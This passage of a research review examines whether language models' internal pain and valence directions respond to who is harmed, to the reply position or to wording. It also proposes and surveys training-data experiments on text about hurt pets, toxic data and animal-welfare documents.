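The embeddings also mostly fail to capture whose pain a sentence describes. When the researchers changed painful sentences from the first person to the third, the average score in the language models fell from +0.84 to −0.07. It rose in the two GloVe embeddings, hardly changed in word2vec, and fell substantially only in fastText, from +0.68 to +0.29. Ferrara checked in three models whether the pronouns alone could explain such a difference. The pain direction separated first-person from third-person pain with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with only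 0.58 to 0.63 for control sentences with the same change of person.

Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that statistical correlations between words cannot by themselves account for these properties. That is right for the kind of correlation they tested, but an average of word vectors is a weak baseline. It gives the same result for "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", so it can't represent who did what to whom, even if the training text contains plenty of that information. Its failure shows that the gap depends on more than a list of words, but patterns in text could still explain it.

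A harder test would use hostile messages without hostile words, such as "I've had someone else redo all of it", which is a rejection even though none of its words is unpleasant. Keeman (2026) similarly wrote scenes without emotion words.

### Praise, and insults that change direction

The harm conversations mostly use "you" and the suffering conversations mostly use "I", so the direction might respond to grammatical person. To check this, the researchers wrote 60 kind messages to the model, 20 each of praise, compassion and validation. These scored −0.10, −0.03 and +0.05 on the pain direction, averaging −0.03. The average was lower than that of the harm conversations in 24 of 25 models.

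This rules out the idea that any message about "you" produces the full effect, but the kind messages still scored 0.32 higher than ordinary conversation. Harm to the model scored 0.78 higher, so kind messages produced about two-fifths of the same rise. The researchers point out that two ordinary categories, philosophical musings and creative requests, score about as high as the kind messages. Even so, it is odd for a compliment (−0.10) to score higher than a bereavement (−0.51) on a direction that represents pain.

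Kindness and harm differ by 0.81 standard deviations on both the fear direction and the negative emotion direction, compared with 0.46 on the pain direction. The units aren't strictly comparable across directions, but the smaller gap suggests that part of the pain reading reflects whom a message is about, regardless of whether the message is good or bad for them.

The next control comes closest to replacing "dog" with "man". The researchers rewrote 60 messages that attack the model so that the user says the same things about themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". They scored both versions against a revised pool in which ordinary conversation averages −0.36. The last column shows how much of the original rise above ordinary conversation remains after the rewrite.

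| Type of message | About the model | About the user | Rise that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger and insults | +0.58 | +0.12 | 51% |
| Denying personhood | +0.70 | +0.19 | 52% |
| Rude criticism | +0.25 | −0.15 | 34% |

The pain reading fell by 0.45 on average when the victim changed and the wording stayed almost the same. This drop was larger than on any single random direction. Fear fell by only about 0.2 and negative emotion by 0.10 to 0.14. In 19 of the 60 pairs, the researchers also had to make small changes beyond the victim, such as dropping a demand for a better answer, but the other 41 pairs still showed a drop of 0.39.

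This is good evidence that the reading depends on more than the wording. The wording still matters, though, since between a third and a half of the rise remained when nobody was attacking the model. The new version may also add a suffering user as well as removing the insult to the model, because a user who writes "I'm an idiot" is probably unhappy, whereas one who writes "You're an idiot" may just be angry.

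### Swapping the user and the assistant

In all these conversations, the victim of the harm is also the model, the assistant and the next speaker. To separate the assistant's role from the others, the researchers first rewrote 159 of the 220 harm conversations so they could apply to anyone. Some of the originals made sense only for an AI, for example because they included a remark about letting it "out of beta". The rewritten set gave nearly the same averages as the original.

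The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the assistant said every line, including the insults and the accounts of suffering. They took readings just before the user's reply. Harm to the user scored +0.46 and the assistant's suffering scored −0.52. Harm again scored higher in all 25 models, so the gap isn't unique to the assistant.

Because the researchers recalculated the z-scores for each condition, these can hide a change in the gap's size. The paper therefore also reports a gap ratio from the raw projections:

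$$G = \frac{(\bar p_{\text{harm}} - \bar p_{\text{suffering}})_{\text{test}}}{(\bar p_{\text{harm}} - \bar p_{\text{suffering}})_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $\bar p$ is an average projection, "harm" means harm to the person about to reply, and "suffering" means the other speaker's own suffering. A ratio of 1 means the gap hasn't changed. For the swap, the median ratio across models was 0.77, so the gap shrank, although the z-scores barely show it.

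### A nurse, a talking dog and a teapot

For the next test, the researchers removed the chat format and labelled the participants "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". Speaker 1 first asks "Who are you?", and Speaker 2 answers with the model's own name or one of eight other identities: Claude, Marie Curie, an AI called ARIA, a nurse called Maria, a talking dog called Rex, a talking teapot, a masochist or a sadist. The rest of the conversation is as before, with Speaker 2 about to reply.

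The table includes five of the nine characters, the swap, and a test that uses fiction. The baseline is the rewritten conversations for the swap and the fiction test, and the conversations with plain speaker labels for the characters.

| Condition | Harm | Other's suffering | Ordinary | Gap | Median gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten conversations | +0.45 | −0.62 | −0.36 | +1.07 | baseline |
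| User and assistant swapped | +0.46 | −0.52 | −0.48 | +0.98 | 0.77 |
| Speaker labels only | +0.55 | −0.51 | −0.70 | +1.07 | baseline |
| Model's own name | +0.57 | −0.72 | −0.54 | +1.29 | 1.00 |
| Maria, a nurse | +0.57 | −0.59 | −0.67 | +1.16 | 1.00 |
| Rex, a talking dog | +0.60 | −0.66 | −0.65 | +1.26 | 1.11 |
| Talking teapot | +0.59 | −0.68 | −0.63 | +1.27 | 1.08 |
| Jack, a masochist | +0.58 | −0.59 | −0.69 | +1.17 | 1.07 |
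| Lines in a novel | +0.24 | −0.30 | −0.24 | +0.55 | 0.22 |

The named character made almost no difference. The reading for harm stayed between +0.57 and +0.60 for all nine characters, and a model insulted as a teapot gave about the same reading as one insulted as Marie Curie.

Two features of the original result changed. With speaker labels alone, the other speaker's suffering scored higher than ordinary conversation, which is further reason to doubt that someone else's suffering lowers the pain reading. The other directions also no longer ranked the user's suffering above harm to the next speaker. On fear, harm had originally scored 0.21 lower than the user's suffering, but with the nine characters it scored 0.05 to 0.25 higher, and on negative emotion it scored 0.09 to 0.18 higher. The pain direction still had by far the largest gap, but it was no longer the only direction on which harm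 to the next speaker scored highest.

Rex is a speaker who receives insults in English and is never injured, so his case doesn't show that these models represent harm to dogs and harm to people similarly. The test also depends on the models treating Speaker 2 as a dog, and they may often not have done so.

Tagliabue and colleagues draw no conclusion from the character tests, because equal readings could mean either that identity doesn't matter to the pain direction or that the models never took on the identities. A single line of conversation assigned each identity. To see whether it lasted, they collected 4,500 replies, covering 20 harm conversations per model and character, and had a language model label them. For Rex, 39% of the post-trained models' replies were in character, 11% were out of character, and the other half were unclear or garbled. The base models did much worse, with 11%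 of replies in character and 54% garbled, and some repeated "I am Maria" in a loop. The labels also depended heavily on the instructions given to the labelling model.

### Harms that only an AI could suffer

A shutdown threat should matter less to a nurse or a teapot than to an AI. The researchers therefore repeated the character test with the original conversations, some of which only make sense for an AI. They compared shutdown threats and pressure to break the model's rules with harms that could happen to anyone, such as gaslighting and insults.

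When Speaker 2 was a human, the dog or the teapot, the AI-specific harms fell by about 0.09 relative to the others (95% interval 0.04 to 0.14), and they fell in 16 of the 25 models. They did not fall when Speaker 2 was Claude or ARIA. One would expect this if identity had some influence, but the effect is less than a tenth of the gap between harm and the other speaker's suffering.

Failed role-play could be hiding a larger effect, but the drop was no bigger where the replies suggest that the character lasted. Seven models had at least one character that stayed in role in half or more of its replies, and their average drop was again 0.09. A looser criterion that included 17 models gave 0.08. This is only weak evidence against a large hidden effect, because the groups are small and a reply in character doesn't prove much about the activations. The conversations also make the role harder to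 keep, since a message that addresses the teapot as an AI contradicts what the teapot has just said about itself.

### The reply position

The fiction test had the strongest effect. Each message became a line that one character says to another in a book the user is writing, so the model was neither the target nor a character. The gap ratio fell to 0.22 and was below 1 in every model.

Part of this drop occurred because the fiction frame reduced the spread of all 420 readings to between 50% and 58% of its former size, even on a random direction. If the gap between harm and suffering had shrunk only in proportion to the overall spread, the ratio would have been a little over 0.5. The rest of the drop is specific to that gap.

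The tests suggest that the pain direction may track the reply position. The gap persists when the target of the attack is about to answer, whether the target is the assistant, the user, Maria or a teapot. It mostly disappears when the attack is a line in a novel. Salvaggio (2026) reached a similar view in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, based on the second version of the paper. The sentences used to derive the pain direction are about an "I", so the direction may include the first-person position of whoever is about to speak. An insult is aimed at that speaker, whereas the user's broken arm is an injury to someone else.

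Tagliabue and colleagues say their tests are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. They list several other possibilities, including a representation of the person a message addresses, of pain specific to AIs, or of the model itself. The readings can't separate these because every reading comes from the point where the model is about to produce text, when it is in one sense always the next speaker, whatever name the conversation gives it.

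A conversation among three people could at least separate the person addressed from the next speaker. Speaker 1 insults Speaker 2, and then either Speaker 2 or Speaker 3 replies. If the reading is high only before Speaker 2's reply, it would depend on the insulted person speaking next. If it is equally high before Speaker 3's reply, it would depend on the insult or on the person insulted.

Ferrara's coworker experiment partly tests this, because the insult is meant for a coworker but the assistant speaks next. In many layers the reading was at least as high as for an insult to the assistant. If the direction responded only to harm to the next speaker, the reading should have been lower for the coworker insult. But the quoted insults still say "you", which may be enough to raise the reading.

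### Why does the user's physical pain score so low?

The messages about physical pain, such as a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone, average −1.43, about 1.1 below ordinary conversation. Tagliabue and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Physical pain may play a smaller part in pretraining text and post-training conversations, so models gain more from representing other kinds of pain accurately. Or representations of physical pain may be of little use to a system without a body, since they are valuable in large part because they help protect a body.

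The first explanation relies on training data, but the researchers don't count any text to support it. Elsewhere in the paper they describe physical pain as well represented in the data, and medical advice alone must supply a great deal of text about it. If a shortage of text had left the model with a partly learned association, its reading should also be closer to that of ordinary conversation, but it is far below that.

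Salvaggio objects that the explanation about bodies goes further than the evidence. The design supports this objection, because only the user suffers physical pain and none of the eleven kinds of harm to the model is bodily. The low reading could therefore come from the kind of pain or from who has it. A conversation in which someone breaks Maria's arm and Maria speaks next would help distinguish these explanations.

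Vocabulary may also contribute. Physical pain ranked between 16th and last of the 21 categories in the static embeddings, which don't model bodies or speakers, and 55% of its words appear in no other category. The researchers found that unusual vocabulary alone doesn't lower a score, since accusations of moral failure have an even larger share of unique words (62%) and rank in the middle. But the particular words could still matter, because the controls used to build the direction included sentences about harmless bodily sensations. Words about the body are therefore on both sides of the subtraction and may add little to the result.

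The reading may also reflect the model's reply. The natural-wording pain direction makes "worthless" and "rejected" more likely, and "calm", "relaxed" and "concern" less likely. A good answer to someone with a kidney stone is calm and concerned. If the activation already contains the tone of that answer, it will have a low reading on this direction, even if the model represents the user's pain well.

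### How people answer insults

Sofroniew and colleagues have evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that emotion readings taken just before the reply anticipate the reply. They wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the answer. In one, the user cheerfully puts all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. Readings just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the average readings over its first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The readings at the two earlier positions had a correlation of only 0.11 with each other.

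This suggests an explanation of the pain results based entirely on patterns in text, though not on which words appear near each other. People who have just been insulted tend to write hurt, defensive or apologetic replies, while people who have just heard about a friend's bereavement or broken arm tend to write something kind or practical. A model has to learn this difference to predict conversations, and it could learn it for any speaker because all kinds of people reply to insults.

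Such a pattern would account for most of the results. It predicts a gap between harm and suffering that persists when the roles or the name change. It also predicts a lower reading for "I'm an idiot", which calls for reassurance, and a much smaller gap in the fiction test, where the reply is probably a comment on the writing. Static embeddings would not show the gap, because they don't encode who answers whom. The pattern explains the praise results less well. People usually answer a compliment warmly, so it is unclear why compliments score higher than ordinary conversation on a pain direction.

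Nobody has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to instruct the model in every conversation to answer only with the word "noted". The gap should nearly disappear if it comes from the planned reply, since all the replies would be the same. Another test would be to compare hostile messages that usually get hurt replies, such as those in quarrels between friends, with equally hostile ones that usually get polite replies, such as complaints to customer service.

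Even if the reply explains the readings, the model may still represent the victim. A model can more easily predict how an insulted person will answer if it represents the insult as bad for that person, and the same representation could produce both the reading and the reply. The embedding control can't distinguish this from a simpler tendency to continue insults with hurt replies, because both require far more than an average of word vectors.

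The same problem would affect a comparison between a message from a user whose dog was hurt and one from a user who saw a stranger get hurt. People offer the dog's owner condolences and perhaps outrage, but they may ask the witness what happened. Those habits of reply could produce a difference between the readings even if the two messages used nearly the same words and the model represented the injuries as equally bad. A simple check would be to ask the model for a one-word answer to both messages.

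## Changing the training text to test the explanation directly

The tests so far change the sentences given to a trained model or add a direction to its activations. But the suspicion about hurt pets concerns the text the model was trained on. If the suspicion is correct, a model trained on calmer writing about hurt pets should give them a less negative reading. Training such a model would test this directly.

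Correlations can't replace experiments that change the training text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* suggests adjusting training data to reach particular frequency thresholds, but its evidence for those thresholds is correlational. With pets, a writer's regard for the animal affects how much they write, how strongly they write and which details they include, so all of these vary together in a corpus. An experimenter can isolate the effect of intensity by changing only that. Comparing a trained model with an untrained copy can't isolate it, because the comparison shows only that training produced the reading, not which texts did.

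### Two models and one difference

The ideal experiment starts with an open corpus and two untrained copies of a model with the same random weights. One copy trains on the corpus as it is. The other trains on the same documents in the same order, but an editor has rewritten every passage about a hurt pet in the flat tone of a police bulletin, keeping the events and the length. To test the amount of such text instead of its emotional intensity, the second corpus would keep a random tenth of those passages and replace the rest with text on other subjects.

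The researcher then gives both models the same sentences. Each model needs its own valence direction, because two training runs may not encode valence in the same way, and the example texts for that direction should contain no pets. Suppose the readings, in standard deviations of a shared set of ordinary sentences, come out like this:

| Training text | Hurt dog | Hurt man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
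| Original corpus | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Calmer pet passages | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |

Rewriting the passages has reduced the gap from 0.4 to 0.1, but the gap also varies by chance between runs with different random seeds. If its standard deviation across seeds is 0.15, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of $0.15\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.21, so a change of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. With five runs per corpus, the standard error falls to about 0.09.

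The editor would probably be another language model, which would leave traces of its style. The original passages should therefore go through the same editor, with instructions to keep their tone. The rewrite should also cover all kinds of pets, since a model can learn about dogs from text about similar animals even when text about dogs is missing.

Even a clear result would not settle whether emotional text is a confound or the cause. Testing sentences about both familiar and unfamiliar cruelty would help. If rewriting the training text weakened the reading for familiar cruelty but not for an unfamiliar case, such as cold tea poured over a dog, the emotional text had mainly attached a tone to familiar stories. If it weakened both readings, the model had learned something more general from that text.

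### The proposal to label, balance and retrain

Someone proposed a similar experiment in a forum debate about whether ChatGPT's drawings reveal how it feels. The discussion, *Generate image that shows your raw feelings when you remember RLHF*, began with a request to the free version of ChatGPT, which produced images that looked pained. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of post-training that uses people's judgements of a model's answers.

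One participant suspected that the model took "raw" to mean sore, so they varied the request. "Raw feelings" about spatulas also looked very bad, but "raw feelings" about a beautiful summer's day looked great. When the request said only "feelings", those about spatulas looked great and those about RLHF looked only a bit bad. "Unfiltered feelings" looked as bad as "raw feelings", so the painful sense of "raw" couldn't be the whole explanation.

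The spatulas are a useful control because ChatGPT has no obvious reason to express resentment toward them, so much of the misery in the RLHF drawing probably came from the phrase. A reply suggested that people tend to write about their "unfiltered" feelings when these are worse than the ones they normally show, and that the model may have learned this pattern.

In the proposed test, a researcher would train a model normally, then use it to find every text in the corpus that mentions unfiltered feelings and label those feelings as good or bad. The researcher would keep equal numbers of good and bad texts, train a new model on the balanced corpus, and ask it for its unfiltered feelings. The proposer called this recipe expensive and guessed that the negativity would disappear, which would mean that "nothing deep is going on". No one who replied reported running the test, and no published study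 seems to have run it either.

The method needs changes for hurt pets. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 passages about hurt pets, of which 9,000 are negative. Keeping equal numbers of negative and other passages leaves 1,000 of each, which changes the tone but also cuts the amount of text by 80%. A second corpus with 2,000 passages in the original proportions would separate the effect of tone from the effect of quantity. Equal numbers are also an odd target for injuries, which are mostly bad for whoever suffers them. It would make more sense to match the tone of the pet passages to that of passages about hurt people. The labelling model might also rate a passage as sadder because it mentions a dog, since the model learned from the unbalanced corpus.

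The result would also mean something different for pets than for ChatGPT's drawings. If the drawings reflected a bad state of ChatGPT's own, one might expect them to stay negative after the balancing, although a model could also learn to describe a bad state cheerfully. But a genuine representation of pets as special victims could disappear along with the emotional text that produced it.

### Toxic text in measured amounts

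The nearest precedent for training models from scratch on different mixtures concerns toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text. They kept this text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They trained two models with different seeds on each of the six mixtures. Each run took less than 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, so all twelve would take at most about 2,300 chip-hours. Many research groups could run a similar experiment with text about hurt pets.

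They then trained linear classifiers to recognise toxic texts from the activations of each model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Average accuracy was about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none, and more of its heads reached high accuracy. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's best toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic in the model trained with 4chan text, compared with about 6 in the other.

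A toy experiment suggests why. A tiny transformer had to represent twelve sequences in a residual stream with only four dimensions, so their directions had to overlap. Li and colleagues measured the overlap of sequence $i$ as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other sequence:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each direction $v$ has length 1. Sequences that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of them. If the same happens with topics in large models, a reading for a rarely discussed kind of victim could include an accidental contribution from something unrelated.

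This is causal evidence that adding one kind of text changes how linearly a model represents a related concept. It doesn't show that readings become more extreme, because a classifier can improve when each group becomes less varied, even if the groups move no further apart. 4chan text differs from ordinary web text in slang, subjects and layout as well as toxicity. Rewriting the same passages in a different tone would avoid much of this other variation.

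### Further training on animal welfare

Other researchers have added text about animals to the training of an existing model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that present concern for animals as part of competent decision-making. None of the documents stated that the model should care about animals. They then asked the model 26 open-ended questions, and another language model graded the answers on up to 13 aspects of moral reasoning.

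The main comparison is with a model trained on questions and answers about animal welfare. The table also shows the results after further training on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Ordinary instruction examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Most of the documents' advantage disappeared during the first 2,500 examples. Both scores rose during the next 2,500, and the question-and-answer model caught up. After 5,000 examples, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

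The effect of animal content is easier to measure by comparing the animal-welfare model with one trained on documents about urban density, which Brazilek and Tidmarsh produced in the same way. The animal-welfare model scored 55.7% and the urban-density model 44.8%, so the content made a difference of about 11 points. The initial gap of 36 points doesn't measure this effect, because both models in that comparison had trained on animal content. The amounts also differed, with about 5.1 million relevant tokens in the documents and 0.19 million in the questions and answers.

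That figure may depend partly on which language model wrote the animal documents. When the researchers kept the same templates but changed the writer, the score was 46.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% with Grok-4-Fast. These results come from single training runs, but they suggest that the choice of writer can matter almost as much as the choice of subject. An experiment that rewrites pet passages should therefore use the same editor throughout.

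The animal documents never mentioned humans, yet they made the model's answers more compassionate towards humans than the urban-density documents did (p = 0.007). The difference remained after instruction tuning (p = 0.009). In a summary of the work, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) suggest that the training builds a general representation of compassion rather than rules about particular beings. That is possible, but they tested the model's answers and not its activations, so the model may instead have learned how a compassionate assistant talks. This second explanation fits another result: documents that described compassion as natural for AI assistants had a larger effect than documents about animal welfare that didn't mention AI.

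The spillover could also hide an effect in the ideal experiment. If calmer text about hurt pets made the readings for the dog and the man both less negative by 0.3, the gap between them would stay the same. The study should report both readings, because a researcher who looked only at the gap would miss a large effect.

### Ten ways of writing about animals

*Assert, don't describe* (2026) changes the style of the training text but keeps its subject fixed, which is closer to varying emotional intensity. Brazilek and Dunn wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, on 100 topics. The two passages in each pair differ in one of ten features. For example, one passage calls an animal stuck in a ventilation shaft "trembling" and "frightened", while its partner calls it "motionless".

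For each feature, they trained one copy of a base model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it, and repeated this with five seeds. They then compared the probabilities that each copy gave to two prepared answers, one favouring animal welfare and one acknowledging the concern but deciding against it. With $n$ as the number of tokens in an answer, the preference score is the average over 50 questions of

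$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{for}}}\log p(\text{for}) - \frac{1}{n_{\text{against}}}\log p(\text{against})$$

The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature than after training on passages without it. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192* | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174* | +0.073* |
| Emotion words | +0.171* | +0.043 |
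| Evaluative claims | +0.164* | +0.039 |
| Narrative structure | +0.162* | +0.029* |
| Severe harm | +0.103* | +0.110* |
| Happening now, not years ago | +0.069* | +0.069* |
| First person | +0.003 | not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064* | −0.072* |
| Hedging | −0.142* | −0.095* |

The +0.171 effect for emotion words means that the typical probability per token of the favourable answer, relative to the other answer, was about 19% higher. So emotional writing can change the stance of at least the smaller model. Severe harm had a similar effect in both models, but the published example compares an animal bleeding from deep cuts with one that shows no distress, which changes the event as well as its intensity.

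Llama's score for favourability to animals fell from 0.774 before the extra training to 0.656 after training with emotion words and 0.485 after training without them. Training on 100 short, similar passages seems to have weakened the model's existing preference, and emotional passages weakened it less. A researcher who compared only the emotional version with the original model would have concluded that emotion words reduce concern for animals. An experiment on pets therefore needs a control model with the same amount of extra training.

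In an earlier version of the study, Brazilek and Dunn measured how well each trained model predicted text about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects, but the passages with moral vocabulary also contained more words typical of the subject, such as "cruelty", while the passages paired with them used words such as "protocol". When the researchers wrote new pairs that shared nearly all of this vocabulary, the effects almost vanished, because training had made the models better at predicting the words without changing the models' stance.

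The final test reduces this problem by using much the same animal-welfare vocabulary in both answers. Their grammar still differs, since the favourable answers are somewhat more declarative and the others contain more concessions. Training on assertive passages might therefore raise the score just by making declarative sentences more likely, which would matter especially for the results on certainty and hedging. Similarly, more emotional text about pets would contain more words such as "collar" and "heartbroken", so a change in a valence reading could partly reflect the model's greater familiarity with those words.

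Neither this study nor the one on urban density measured valence activations. A model can favour an answer about animal welfare without its valence activations for a hurt animal becoming more negative, and the reverse is also possible. Both teams published their training texts, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh also published model checkpoints, so other researchers could measure these activations fairly easily. That would test how a little more text about animals affects a model that has already seen a huge amount, but not how the model acquired its original valence activations.

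### What each stage of training contributed

Comparing versions of a model from different stages of training is cheaper than changing a corpus. One can divide the reading of a finished model into

$$r_{\text{final}} = r_{\text{untrained}} + (r_{\text{base}} - r_{\text{untrained}}) + (r_{\text{final}} - r_{\text{base}})$$

The first bracket is the contribution of pretraining, and the second is the contribution of post-training. Neither isolates the effect of the text about hurt pets, because the first covers the whole pretraining corpus.

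Checkpoints saved during pretraining can show when an emotion direction becomes usable. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, gave successive checkpoints of the model CrystalCoder the same brief training on dialogue and then steered them with directions for six emotions. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, and then the effect rose sharply. Before that point, the model could already express anger when prompted to. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and responded more weakly.

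Outrage about cruelty to a dog and grief over its death might therefore begin to affect a model's behaviour at different points in training. Anger may have come first because the corpus contained more angry text, or because anger is easier to separate from other emotions. She and colleagues didn't change the corpus, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Tagliabue and colleagues found that their pain direction separated painful sentences from controls about equally well in base and post-trained models, and they infer that it emerges during pretraining. Static word vectors can achieve much of that separation, so the stronger evidence is that the gap between harm to the model and user suffering also appeared in every base model. Post-training did affect what the models wrote under steering, with the words "pain" and "hurt" appearing in 9.9% of the post-trained models'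 texts and 0.8% of the base models'.

OLMo-2 32B had a valence direction before valence had much effect on its choices. Berg and Kaiser calculated the direction separately for the base model and after each stage of post-training. The cosine similarity between the base and final versions was 0.995, so pretraining had already produced almost the same direction. Yet the effect of hidden valence on the choice of zone was still small after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and emerged mainly during the next stage, preference optimisation. The results were the same whether they used the final model's direction throughout or each checkpoint's own.

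Part of this change may come from the model getting better at answering the question. The visible descriptions of the zones also had little effect on the base model's choices and gained influence over the same stages, so the base model may have been bad at the task. The stable direction doesn't show that individual readings are stable, because a reading also depends on the activation. Post-training could make the reading for a hurt dog much more negative without changing the direction.

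Sofroniew and colleagues measured such changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by applying the same emotion vectors at the reply position in the base and post-trained versions. The two versions' readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Post-training shifted the readings towards lower valence and arousal. The pattern of shifts was almost the same for both kinds of prompt (r = 0.90), though the shifts were somewhat larger for the challenging ones. The differences grew in later layers, which fits the idea that these layers reflect the tone of the coming reply.

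Post-training may therefore account for part of a particular reading. A high "sad" reading for a message about a dead dog would include some of the general shift towards gloom. Comparing it with the reading for a message about a dead stranger would remove that part if post-training had shifted both equally. Some of the shift would remain if the comparison were with a neutral message, because the shift was larger for challenging prompts.

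To compare training stages for pets, researchers would need only the sentences about the dog and the man and a model with public base and final versions, such as OLMo-2 32B. If the base model already showed the full gap between the two readings, post-training would not be needed to explain it. If the gap appeared only in the final version, web stories about pets could not fully explain it, and researchers would have to examine the example answers and preferences used in post-training. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.
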